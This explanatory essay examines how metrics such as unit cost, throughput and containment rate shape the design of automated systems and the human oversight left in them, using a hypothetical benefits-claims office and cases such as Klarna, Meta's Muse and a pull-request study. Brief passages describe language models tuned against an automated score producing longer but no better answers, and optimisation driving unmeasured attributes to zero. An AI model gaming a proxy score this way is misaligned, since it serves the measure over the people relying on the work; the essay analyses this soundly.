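# How performance metrics shape the design of automated systems, including human oversight

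## Automated systems and the people who oversee them

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human formerly carried out. Thermostats, autopilots and programs that approve loans all fit that definition. Few such systems run entirely without people. Somebody sets them up, deals with the cases they cannot handle, watches for faults and is responsible for the results.

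An organisation that automates work can usually choose among several designs, which differ in speed, price, how often they fail and how much they leave for people to do. To choose, it needs a metric, which is a quantity for comparing designs or judging a running system, such as cost per case or the number of accidents per million flights. Employing people to check a machine's work raises the cost per case but may prevent accidents, so the choice of metric can determine how many of them remain.

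A hypothetical office decides claims for a public benefit. Its staff read each claim, work out what the claimant is owed and send the letter. Its managers now want software to do some or all of this work. The software could just sort the mail, or it could grant, refuse and pay claims without anyone checking.

### Kinds and levels of automation

Many designs lie between those extremes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system does into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each class separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the claims office, acquiring information means collecting forms, payslips and bank records. Analysis means working out the claimant's income and comparing it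 with the rules. The decision is whether to grant or refuse the claim, and carrying it out means issuing the payment and the letter. Software could do all of the collecting and half of the analysis while a caseworker still made every decision.

Researchers often describe the degree of automation using a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. The handbook chapter *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a simplified version. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a fixed time. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. Afterwards, it always tells the person something at level 7, tells them something on request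 at level 8, and tells them only what it selects at level 9. At level 10 the person plays no part.

Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4. When another aircraft comes too close, the system issues an instruction such as "climb", which the pilots should start to follow within five seconds. The system cannot move the controls, and pilots may disregard the instruction when they are sure it is wrong.

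Automating the early functions also affects what a person can do about the later ones. Inagaki gives the example of an engine that catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the warning system delays the bell until the aircraft reaches a certain height (400 feet, say) or until some seconds after it passes the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. Designers filter alarms this way because too many signals can cause trouble, but the filter also determines what information the crew has. A caseworker who decides every claim from a software-generated summary is in a similar position. Her decisions are nominally manual, but she cannot correct an error that the summary leaves out.

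A lower level of automation is not always safer. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a warning that the ground was close, but they forgot to retract the speed brake, a panel that slows the aircraft, which they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that automatically retracted the brake at maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once. This argument for automation that acts without the pilot's approval is based on safety rather than saving money.

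Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers choose a level of automation primarily by its effects on human performance. *Designing automation for human use* (2010), which presents the same model, lists four areas to examine: mental workload, situation awareness (how well operators grasp what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the costs of the consequences of its decisions and actions are secondary criteria. Ranking the criteria this way is itself a choice of metric. A reliable design that left its operators inattentive and out of practice would do badly on the primary criteria, but a manager who wants to clear a backlog might never look at them.

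Designers may not be able to predict much from the levels. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which operators ran complex industrial processes, and report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance. This is a serious objection to using the scale to choose the right design. It is a weaker objection to using the functions and levels to describe designs, which is all that comparing designs by metric requires.

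### Three rules for dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which tasks people do and which the machine does. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, begin their review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance to ensure safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer to both is very seldom yes, so most tasks need some division between people and machines. Inagaki, following William Rouse's 1991 classification, describes three traditional rules for dividing them. Each rule has a built-in metric, whether or not the designer thinks of it as one.

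Under the comparison rule, each function goes to whichever performs it better. The classic aid is the Fitts list, which comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In substance it reads:

| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly |
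| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

This rule uses performance on each function as its metric. Inagaki reports Sheridan's complaint that a designer who wants to use the list needs data about the particular context, and that such data are mostly unavailable. Even a correct entry may hold only part of the time, because people tire after long hours and do worse under time pressure. The list is also dated. Dickerson and colleagues observe that newer systems rival or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human, and they suggest that allocation may have to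 depend more on context and less on a binary choice.

Sheridan, following an argument Nehemiah Jordan made in 1963, would keep the facts about what people and machines each do best but stop treating them as competitors, since they complement each other. This also changes the metric, because the designer now has to measure how well the two perform together. A caseworker may be slower than software at calculating an entitlement and no better at reading the rules, but still improve the result by noticing that a payslip belongs to somebody else. The 1951 report itself urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. Lisanne Bainbridge later made this difficulty famous as one of the "ironies of automation".

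The leftover rule, a name that goes back to Bailey in 1982, is simpler. The designer automates everything that technology can handle and leaves the rest to people. The metric is the share of functions that the machine performs, and a higher share always counts as better, even if the remaining tasks do not make a sensible job. In the claims office, software would process the complete and typical claims, and the caseworkers would be left with the illegible forms, the contradictory records and the task of monitoring the software. They would become overseers by default, without anyone having asked whether they were good at it or still saw enough ordinary claims to recognise an odd one.

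Under the economic rule, each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever costs less, so a person may keep a task that a machine could do. Inagaki's later account in Japanese, *機能配分* ("Function allocation", 2018), applies the rule to the system as a whole, dividing tasks to minimise the cost of developing and operating it. The two versions can lead to different allocations. For example, a document reader might cost more than the clerk it replaces on one task but still pay for itself once other tasks use its output.

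Neither version of the rule requires anyone to count the claimant's loss from a wrong refusal. If a designer included that loss, the cheapest division of work might involve more checking. The instruction "Give the task to whichever is cheaper" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which costs count.

Inagaki objects that the leftover and economic rules take no account of the people who will do the work. Operators may be unsure whether they or the machine are responsible for a function, and the job left to them may not be satisfying. He also objects that these rules, like the comparison rule, are static, meaning that they specify who does what but not when. A permanent assignment of functions would be useless to airline pilots, who usually steer and control the climb themselves at take-off, often give both to the automation during the cruise, and may take one of them back for the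 landing.

The alternative is adaptive automation, in which control shifts between person and machine according to criteria such as the operator's workload or performance, or a change in the surroundings. The claims office could similarly pass a claim to a caseworker whenever the records conflict. These criteria are also metrics, so metrics are used while the system runs as well as when its designers compare plans.

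People other than engineers also make these choices. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that those who commission, sponsor and use a system should consider the subject, as well as those who design it. If the managers of the claims office award the contract to the bidder with the lowest price per claim, for example, they have applied the economic rule before any engineer has listed the functions, and they may not know that they have allocated any functions.

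### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight covers all the ways people monitor, check, correct or stop an automated system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it similarly, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Human review is a narrower activity in which a person examines a single case or action. For example, a caseworker reviews a claim by reading it alongside the software's proposed refusal, while a manager who sees that refusals have doubled in a week and switches the software off is exercising oversight without reviewing any claims. An office that reviews every claim could still miss a fault that shows only in the pattern across many of them.

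The most useful distinction between forms of oversight is when they occur. Approval comes before the action. At level 5 of the scale, the system acts only after a person agrees. At level 6, the person has a limited time to object before the system acts. The difference is large in practice because it determines what happens when nobody responds. If the caseworker is off sick, a system that needs approval leaves the claim waiting, while a system with a timed veto refuses it. An office that measures itself by claims finished per week therefore has a reason to prefer the veto.

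In monitoring, a person watches the system while it runs and can step in, as pilots do with an autopilot. In the claims office, someone might follow decisions on a screen and be able to halt a batch before the payments go out. The organisation does not have to approve each action separately, but monitoring works only if the person can see what matters and has the means and time to stop the process.

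Sampled checks and appeals take place after the action. In a sampled check, the office has a person work through some decided claims again. If it picks the claims at random, it also finds errors that nobody has complained about. Claimants start appeals themselves, so the office does not have to look for the errors, but appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals because people who were wrongly paid have little reason to appeal. Both methods suit decisions that can be corrected later, which excludes errors that cause an aircraft collision. Even in benefit claims the correction is incomplete, since a wrongly refused claimant who receives arrears has still spent months without the money.

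A highly automated system can still have a good deal of human oversight. For example, software could decide and pay every claim by itself while caseworkers recheck a sample each week and hear every appeal. Less automated systems sometimes have little oversight, as when a person formally approves each action but has no real chance to judge it.

The popular phrase "human in the loop" blurs the distinctions between several roles. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to give feedback that a model could learn from. A person who labels training data and a person who can stop a payment are both "in the loop" in some sense, but only the second can prevent an error in the case she is handling.

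AI agents are programs that carry out many steps of a task with little direct human involvement. Developers build them to ask the user for approval as they run, so the user takes on several of these roles at once. She has to pursue her own goal, approve individual actions and monitor the whole sequence, while the agent produces intermediate steps faster than she can meaningfully review them.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that agent developers largely measure success by task outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput (tasks finished per unit of time), and treat oversight as separate from the quality of the system. Their position paper supports this claim with a citation, not a survey of developers, so it is better taken as an informed description than as a measured fact. Where the description holds, two agents that finish the same tasks with equal speed and accuracy get the same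 score, even if a user can follow and stop only one of them.

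## How a metric selects one design over another

A metric reduces a design with many attributes to one number, and an attribute that does not change the number cannot change the choice.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric as a rule, used to make decisions, that assigns a number to each possible state of a system. Numbers have an order, so the metric also ranks the designs. Without a metric there may be no ranking, because one design can be faster and another more accurate.

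An objective is a metric that the designer tries to make as large or as small as possible, such as the cost per claim. A constraint is a limit, such as "no more than 3% of decisions wrong", that every acceptable design must meet whatever its score on the objective. The same quantity can serve as either, with different results. An office that minimises errors will spend any amount to remove one more, but if it only caps them at 3%, it sees no benefit in reaching 2%.

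Official guidance often combines minimum requirements with ranking by a metric. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for comparing ways to spend public money, tells officials to list the attributes any option must have, such as affordability, and use them to narrow a long list of options to a short one. Officials then rank the short list by a summary metric, such as the value of the benefits to society minus the costs.

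A proxy is a metric that stands in for something harder to measure. The claims office wants people to receive what the law entitles them to, but to know how often that happens, it would have to redo all 100,000 claims a year. It might count successful appeals instead, although that count leaves out nearly everyone the office has overpaid. Manheim and Garrabrant treat it as normal that decision makers know too little to act on their true goal and so act on a proxy.

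### Four designs for the claims office

Suppose the office has four designs to choose from. All the figures are invented.

| Design | Claims a day | Unit cost | Wrong decisions | Hours to repair a fault | Days to adopt a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff decide | 400 | $30 | 3% | 1 | 5 |
| B: full automation | 20,000 | $2 | 5% | 24 | 80 |
| C: automation, with staff reviewing flagged claims | 2,000 | $8 | 2% | 8 | 30 |
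| D: automation, with rules that staff can edit | 10,000 | $5 | 4% | 6 | 2 |

Unit cost is the office's recorded spending per claim, excluding losses from errors. With 250 working days a year, the office needs to decide 400 claims a day, which is exactly how many its staff can decide under A.

B is best on throughput and unit cost, C on errors, A on repairs and D on rule changes, so the office cannot rule out any design without deciding which measures matter.

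Suppose the buyer always minimises unit cost. The design it chooses still depends on the constraints it sets. With no constraints, it buys B, at $2 a claim. If it must be able to adopt a new rule within 30 days, B no longer qualifies and the cheapest remaining design is D, at $5. If it instead caps wrong decisions at 3%, it buys C, at $8. If it requires both that cap and the ability to adopt a new rule within a week, only A qualifies, at $30.

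A small change in a constraint can also change which design is chosen. If errors were capped at 4% instead of 3%, with no other limit, the office would choose D over C and save $300,000 a year, but make 2,000 more wrong decisions. Whoever sets the cap makes that trade-off, perhaps without calculating it.

The office could avoid the cliff edge by putting a price on errors and adding it to the unit cost. The full cost of a claim is the unit cost plus the expected loss from errors, whoever bears that loss. If a wrong decision causes a loss of $400, design B has a full cost of $2 + 5% × $400 = $22. The office may count only part of the loss, however, and the total it uses to compare the designs then depends on how much it counts:

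| Loss counted per wrong decision | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $2 | $8 | $5 |
| $100 | $33 | $7 | $10 | $9 |
| $200 | $36 | $12 | $12 | $13 |
| $400 | $42 | $22 | $16 | $21 |

If the office counts the full $400 loss from each wrong decision, C has the lowest cost. If it counts only $100 of that loss, B has the lowest cost at $7, although its full cost is still $22. B and C tie at $200 because C costs $600,000 a year more to run than B and prevents 3,000 more wrong decisions, which is $200 for each one prevented.

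*The Green Book* calls a figure like this a switching value, the value an assumption would have to reach before an option stopped being value for money. The office may never know the loss precisely, but to choose between B and C, it only needs to know whether the loss is above or below $200.

D never has the lowest total, whatever loss the office counts, because it beats B only when the loss exceeds $300 and C only when the loss is below $150. D's main advantage is that staff can change a rule in two days, which the total doesn't reflect. Adding the cost of errors improves the metric, but it still leaves out three of the table's columns.

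### Why unmeasured attributes suffer

Leaving D's advantage out of the sum causes people to overlook it but doesn't make D worse. But when people are paid for the measured attributes, an unmeasured one can get worse.

The standard account comes from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal hires an agent whose work has several parts. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each part and bears a personal cost that depends on the total effort. The principal receives the benefits but sees only imperfect measures of performance, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The principal does not mind risk, but the agent may.

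For one measured task, the best contract maximises

*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*α²σ²

where *t* is the agent's effort on each part, *B* the benefit, *C* the cost of effort, α the bonus rate, *r* the agent's dislike of risk and σ² the noise in the measure. The agent chooses *t* in response to α. A noisier measure makes his income more of a gamble, so the best bonus rate is lower.

A second task that nobody can measure lowers the best bonus rate further if the two tasks compete for the agent's attention. Extra effort on the measured task takes some effort away from the other, and the principal has to subtract the value of that lost effort from her gain. If the loss is large enough, the best bonus rate is zero or negative.

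Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest case is a contractor who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worth nothing without some of that care, and that the contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and divide them as the owner asks. If she pays a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on finishing sooner earns him more, so he stops taking care. A fixed wage is therefore the best contract, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

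Similarly, a software vendor that the claims office pays per decided claim has a reason to put its engineers to work on speed and none to have them improve the letters that explain a refusal. But the result depends on the assumptions. Some work helps with both tasks. If the vendor cleans up the claimants' records, the software may become faster and more accurate, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then supports a larger bonus. The assumption that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part is also strong, since a correct payment still has value when the letters are badly written.

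The model also includes remedies other than lower bonuses. An employer who cannot reward a task can instead forbid the activities that compete with it. An employer can also divide the work so that one person has the easily measured tasks and another has the rest. The office could pay one team partly by volume and give a separate team, on fixed pay, the job of checking decisions.

### Goodhart's law

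The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. A better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart meant real regularities, not spurious correlations, and that these regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

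Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and each affects the choice of design differently.

The regressional variant arises whenever the proxy is imperfect. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck and measurement error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the claims office, suppose ten vendors each run a trial on 500 claims, and every product has a true error rate of 5%. By chance, the best trial would typically show an error rate of about 3.5%. An office that bought that product expecting 3.5% would get about 5%, even though no vendor had cheated.

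This variant affects every choice made on imperfect data, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. According to *Embedded Agency*, it is the easiest variant to allow for, because a buyer can use Bayes' rule. In practice, the buyer moves each trial result towards the average, and moves it further when the trial is small.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes a metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among offices staffed by people, the faster ones might also be more accurate, because experienced caseworkers are both. A buyer who therefore used speed as a proxy for accuracy would choose B, which is fifty times as fast as the staff but has the highest error rate in the table. Automation makes this mistake more likely because it can take a metric far outside the range anyone has observed.

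The causal variant requires somebody to intervene, not just select. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models that developers tune against an automated score, gives answer length as a possible example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. If the score rewards length, tuning produces longer answers that are no better.

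Picking one of four finished designs is selection, but installing it is an intervention that can change the conditions the metric depended on. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to building so many windmills that they change the wind speeds the builder relied on. The number of appeals might be a fair proxy for errors while caseworkers explain each refusal by phone. If the new software ends those calls, appeals could fall because claimants no longer know what to challenge, even if there are just as many errors.

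The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. A well-known example is the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A vendor who knows which test claims the office will use to judge bids can prepare the software for them. Claimants may also adapt once they learn how the software evaluates claims. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) models this kind of manipulation in settings such as consumer credit, and finds that averaging several scoring models lowers the costs of manipulation.

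A proxy can still be useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the metric as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. It examines how *G* changes among candidates that score above a threshold as the threshold rises.

If the goal and the gap between metric and goal both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the expected value of the goal keeps rising with the metric score. When the goal and the gap are independent, with variances of 4 and 1, each extra point on the metric corresponds to an expected gain of about 0.8 of a point on the goal. But as selection gets stricter, the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero. A buyer could therefore trust such a metric to find good finalists but not to rank them.

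The outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, with extreme values far more common than on a bell curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large discrepancy. Their case also links large discrepancies to low values of the goal, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier work that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless or harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier.

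These results describe what happens as selection becomes stronger without limit. An office comparing four designs applies very little selection pressure, much less than software that tests thousands of variants against one score.

### Purchase, tuning and competition

A metric can affect a system's design when an organisation buys the system, when staff adjust it in operation, and when firms that use different designs compete.

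A buyer choosing from a short list may use a metric as simple as price. EU countries spend around €2 trillion a year on public procurement, according to the European Court of Auditors (2023). According to eolas Magazine's *Procurement report*, most of their tenders use the lowest price as the only criterion, and eight member states awarded over 80% of contracts on price alone.

Those figures cover all goods and services, not just automation. A buyer who chooses on price can still require quality in the specification. For example, an office that takes the lowest price will buy C if its specification allows at most 3% of decisions to be wrong, and B if it sets no limit on errors.

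Designers tune a system through many small changes and can judge each one by the same metric. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that gradually raises its score on a proxy covering only some of the attributes people care about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If any of them were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly to gain more of something the proxy rewards.

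One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy they give the system includes only revenue and engagement. In the model, total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy adds up revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Early gains in the proxy can raise total value before later gains reduce it, so a trial that ends early might look like a success.

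The theorem describes the gradual tuning of a system better than the purchase of one. A buyer who picks B accepts 5% wrong decisions, not the worst possible error rate, because nobody offers a design that bad. But an office that buys C could set its software to flag slightly fewer claims each month to save money, and after a few years it might be running something close to B without having chosen it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by revising the proxy at intervals as conditions change. For the office, that could mean reconsidering what to count each time it reviews the settings.

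Competition can favour a design even if no manager chooses it by the metric. Suppose private contractors decide claims for many offices. A contractor using B spends $2 a claim, and one using C spends $8. If the offices compare only prices, the contractor using B wins the work and the one using C shrinks, however much its managers care about errors.

The result changes if the contract makes contractors pay more than $200 for each wrong decision. The contractor running C then has lower total costs and can offer the lower price. Competition thus favors designs that reduce the costs firms bear themselves, which don't necessarily include the claimants' losses.

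This part of the argument has less support than the others. Manheim and Garrabrant do not model firms, and they mention evolutionary selection, in which the survivors of one round shape the next, only in a footnote.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that independent businesses usually face much stronger financial incentives than employees do. Fast-food franchisees, for example, pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Strong incentives can work for a franchisee because he also owns the long-term value of the business and will not want to run it down. A claims contractor owns its software but does not bear the claimants' losses, so a low fixed price encourages it to economise, and nothing offsets that unless the contract charges it for errors.

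### Judgement and several metrics at once

One objection is that managers don't have to choose by a single number. They can read the whole table, see that B needs 80 days to adopt a new rule, and choose D even though it never has the lowest total. They can also use several metrics together, which makes it harder for a vendor to look good by excelling at one.

This objection has some theoretical support. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies for the same goal might produce a more robust one, partly because their errors would average out, but they leave this for future work. Manheim and Garrabrant expect several metrics to behave much like one. Both could be right, because averaging reduces errors that differ from metric to metric but can't correct for an attribute that all the metrics omit.

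The official rules for British public spending have long called for judgement. *The Green Book* defines value for money as a balanced judgement that includes risks, effects on different groups, and costs and benefits that nobody can price. One of its summary metrics is the benefit-cost ratio, the value of a project's benefits divided by its costs. But a government review in 2020 concluded that decisions often relied heavily on this ratio.

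The finance ministry revised its guidance, but the problem persisted. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) reports complaints that some projects could get funding only if their benefit-cost ratio exceeded a threshold such as 1.0 or 2.0. People preparing proposals then had a reason to look for more benefits to put a monetary value on, rather than make a rounded assessment. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it occurred even though officials already had written guidance not to decide by one number.

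The evidence is limited because it comes largely from consultation with public bodies, experts and others, some of whom wanted more money for their regions. The review found no conclusive evidence for the claim, made by many of those consulted, that the method itself favoured London and the south-east. Still, HM Treasury accepted that officials were putting too much emphasis on the ratio, which was a criticism of its own system.

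The 2026 edition of *The Green Book* goes further by telling officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below some threshold. It also recommends a summary table that sets unpriced effects and risks beside the priced ones. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) claims that decisions no longer rest on a single metric, but it supports this mainly by describing the new guidance. It also concedes that the approach is not yet routine enough in departments to last without active policing.

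As the objection says, a metric need not settle a choice, but judgement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It probably works best at purchase, when several people may examine a few options at length. A supervisor who adjusts the software every month is less likely to reopen the whole comparison, and a contractor that loses business on price may get no chance to explain its judgement. Judgement also needs information, since a manager can count B's 80 days against it only if somebody has estimated that figure before the office signs the contract.

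## Throughput and unit cost

Suppose an operator finishes *N* cases in a period of length *T* and records spending of *S*, which as before leaves out the losses from errors. Then

throughput = *N* / *T*

unit cost = *S* / *N*

When spending is fixed, raising throughput lowers unit cost. Under design A, the claims office spends $12,000 a day to decide 400 claims, so if the same staff decided 800, the unit cost would fall from $30 to $15. Higher throughput may not save money if the extra speed adds to spending or the office has no use for it. Design B can decide 20,000 claims in an eight-hour day, but this office has only about 400 a day to decide, which would take B roughly ten minutes. The office therefore gains little from B's speed, but it saves money on every claim because B's unit cost is low.

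Both formulas contain *N*, so both depend on what counts as a finished case. Suppose B wrongly refuses a claim, and the claimant reapplies and gets her money. The office has made two decisions at $2 each. If it counts decisions, the error raises throughput and leaves unit cost unchanged. If it counts claimants who received the right answer, it has finished one case at a cost of $4.

### Contacts and solved problems

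The same ambiguity arises in customer service, where a company can count contacts (calls or chats) or solved problems. Companies that use chatbots may also track the containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person. A higher containment rate looks like a saving because a chatbot costs less than an employee, but a customer who gives up on the chatbot and calls again the next day also counts as contained.

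Suppose a thousand customers each have one problem. A company's chatbot answers every contact first, at $1 each, and can solve 400 of the problems. The other 600 need an employee, who always solves the problem and costs another $8. The company can have the chatbot pass these problems on immediately or only on the customer's third contact.

| | Passed on at once | Passed on at third contact | Same, but 200 customers give up after two |
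|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| Contacts that reach a person | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Containment rate | 40% | 73% | 80% |
| Total cost | $5,800 | $7,000 | $5,200 |
| Cost per contact | $5.80 | $3.18 | $2.60 |
| Problems solved | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cost per solved problem | $5.80 | $7.00 | $6.50 |

Making customers try three times raises the containment rate from 40% to 73% and cuts the cost per contact almost in half, but the company spends more and solves no more problems. If 200 of the customers give up, total cost also falls below its original level. A manager who looked only at the budget would see a real saving, and would have to count solved problems to learn that it came from customers giving up.

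McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* gives a similar hypothetical, in which a chatbot handles 90% of disputes without a human agent, but customers call back three days later and the total cost per contact rises. Because repeat calls also increase the number of contacts, which can hold down the cost per contact, the cost per solved problem is a safer measure. McKinsey also reports that one bank expected to automate its calls about car-loan payments easily, then found that AI could handle only 20% of them without significant risk. McKinsey has an interest in selling redesigned operations, but the case shows that a category of calls can look easier to automate than the individual calls are.

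### Klarna's AI assistant

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to OpenAI, after a month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from the assistant.

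Those figures mostly count contacts, but Klarna also published some that come closer to measuring solved problems. In an announcement reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna claimed that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers settled their errands in under two minutes instead of eleven. If that is right, Klarna was not simply making people ask again and again, as in the invented example. However, all of these numbers came from Klarna itself.

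In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the work and that this had led to lower quality (Fortune, 2025). He wanted to invest in human support. Yet Klarna claimed in its results for the first quarter of 2025 that customer satisfaction had held steady while customer service costs fell by 40% in two years, from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction, according to Customer Experience Dive.

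Both accounts may be true, since average satisfaction can hold steady while customers with complicated problems get worse service. The cost figure is also hard to interpret. A transaction is a purchase, not a request for help, so the figure would fall if customers bought more without asking more questions. The two years it covers also began about a year before the assistant went live.

Klarna kept the assistant. In September 2025, Siemiatkowski said the company had "over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months trying to correct course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). By November he was crediting the assistant with the work of more than 850 full-time employees and savings of $60 million, and Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) quotes him as saying that hiring was not the right approach for the moment.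 The company had made an exception for freelance customer service agents.

Klarna is useful evidence that a cost metric can shape a design, because the person in charge said it had. It is much weaker evidence of how much damage resulted, since he gave no measure of quality. The correction may also be partly due to competition. Shoppers who dislike Klarna's service can pay another way, but people claiming a public benefit can't take their claim to a different office.

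### Human callers for Meta's Muse

A different metric had nearly the opposite effect at Meta in September 2026. The company's personal AI agent, Muse, can phone US businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. Some calls failed because of how the businesses reacted. One employee reported that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was an AI.

Meta responded by letting Muse hand requests to trained contractors, who placed the calls themselves. It tested this with half of its employees. According to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a vice-president wrote internally that some tests indicated human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an internal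 announcement describing the purpose of the human layer as "for calls to get completed".

Each call made by a contractor would count as a failure under the containment rate, but it counts as a success under the completion rate if the customer gets the haircut. Bringing people back therefore made sense under the completion rate. But these people were doing the agent's work, not checking it, so a completion metric can increase human labour without increasing human oversight.

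The completion rate also failed to capture some problems. Employees objected that the contractors might see sensitive information, and one tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call. Another found in a transcript that a contractor had made a racist reference. The vice-president conceded that starting without proper disclosure was a mistake and said that Meta had temporarily withdrawn the feature. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* that in November Meta made phone calls available to Muse users with a paid subscription.

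Google's earlier phone agent, Duplex, also relied on people. Shivam writes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and people had to intervene in 15% of the rest, so people took part in about 36% of calls. A count of finished bookings would not have shown this human involvement or the cost of each booking.

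### Code written and software released

Software development offers better data because developers' tools record each step. A developer saves a set of edits as a commit and submits finished work as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. A release packages the result for users. A company could count commits, pull requests, or releases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months through AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

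The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Other things changed at the company too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. He and colleagues estimated that effect by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting the tools. To remove company-wide trends, they used developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output at the April 2026 level of use.

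Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Splitting work into smaller pieces was also an obvious way to game the target. The researchers checked for this and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These results are evidence against gaming, but they can't establish that the additional code was valuable.

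Unit cost also looks good for the company, at least if it is measured per pull request. Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the tool cost per pull request rose about tenfold. But salaries are much larger. If a developer costs $10,000 a month, an invented figure, the cost per pull request falls from $472 ($10,000 for 21.2 pull requests) to $245 ($10,856 for 44.3).

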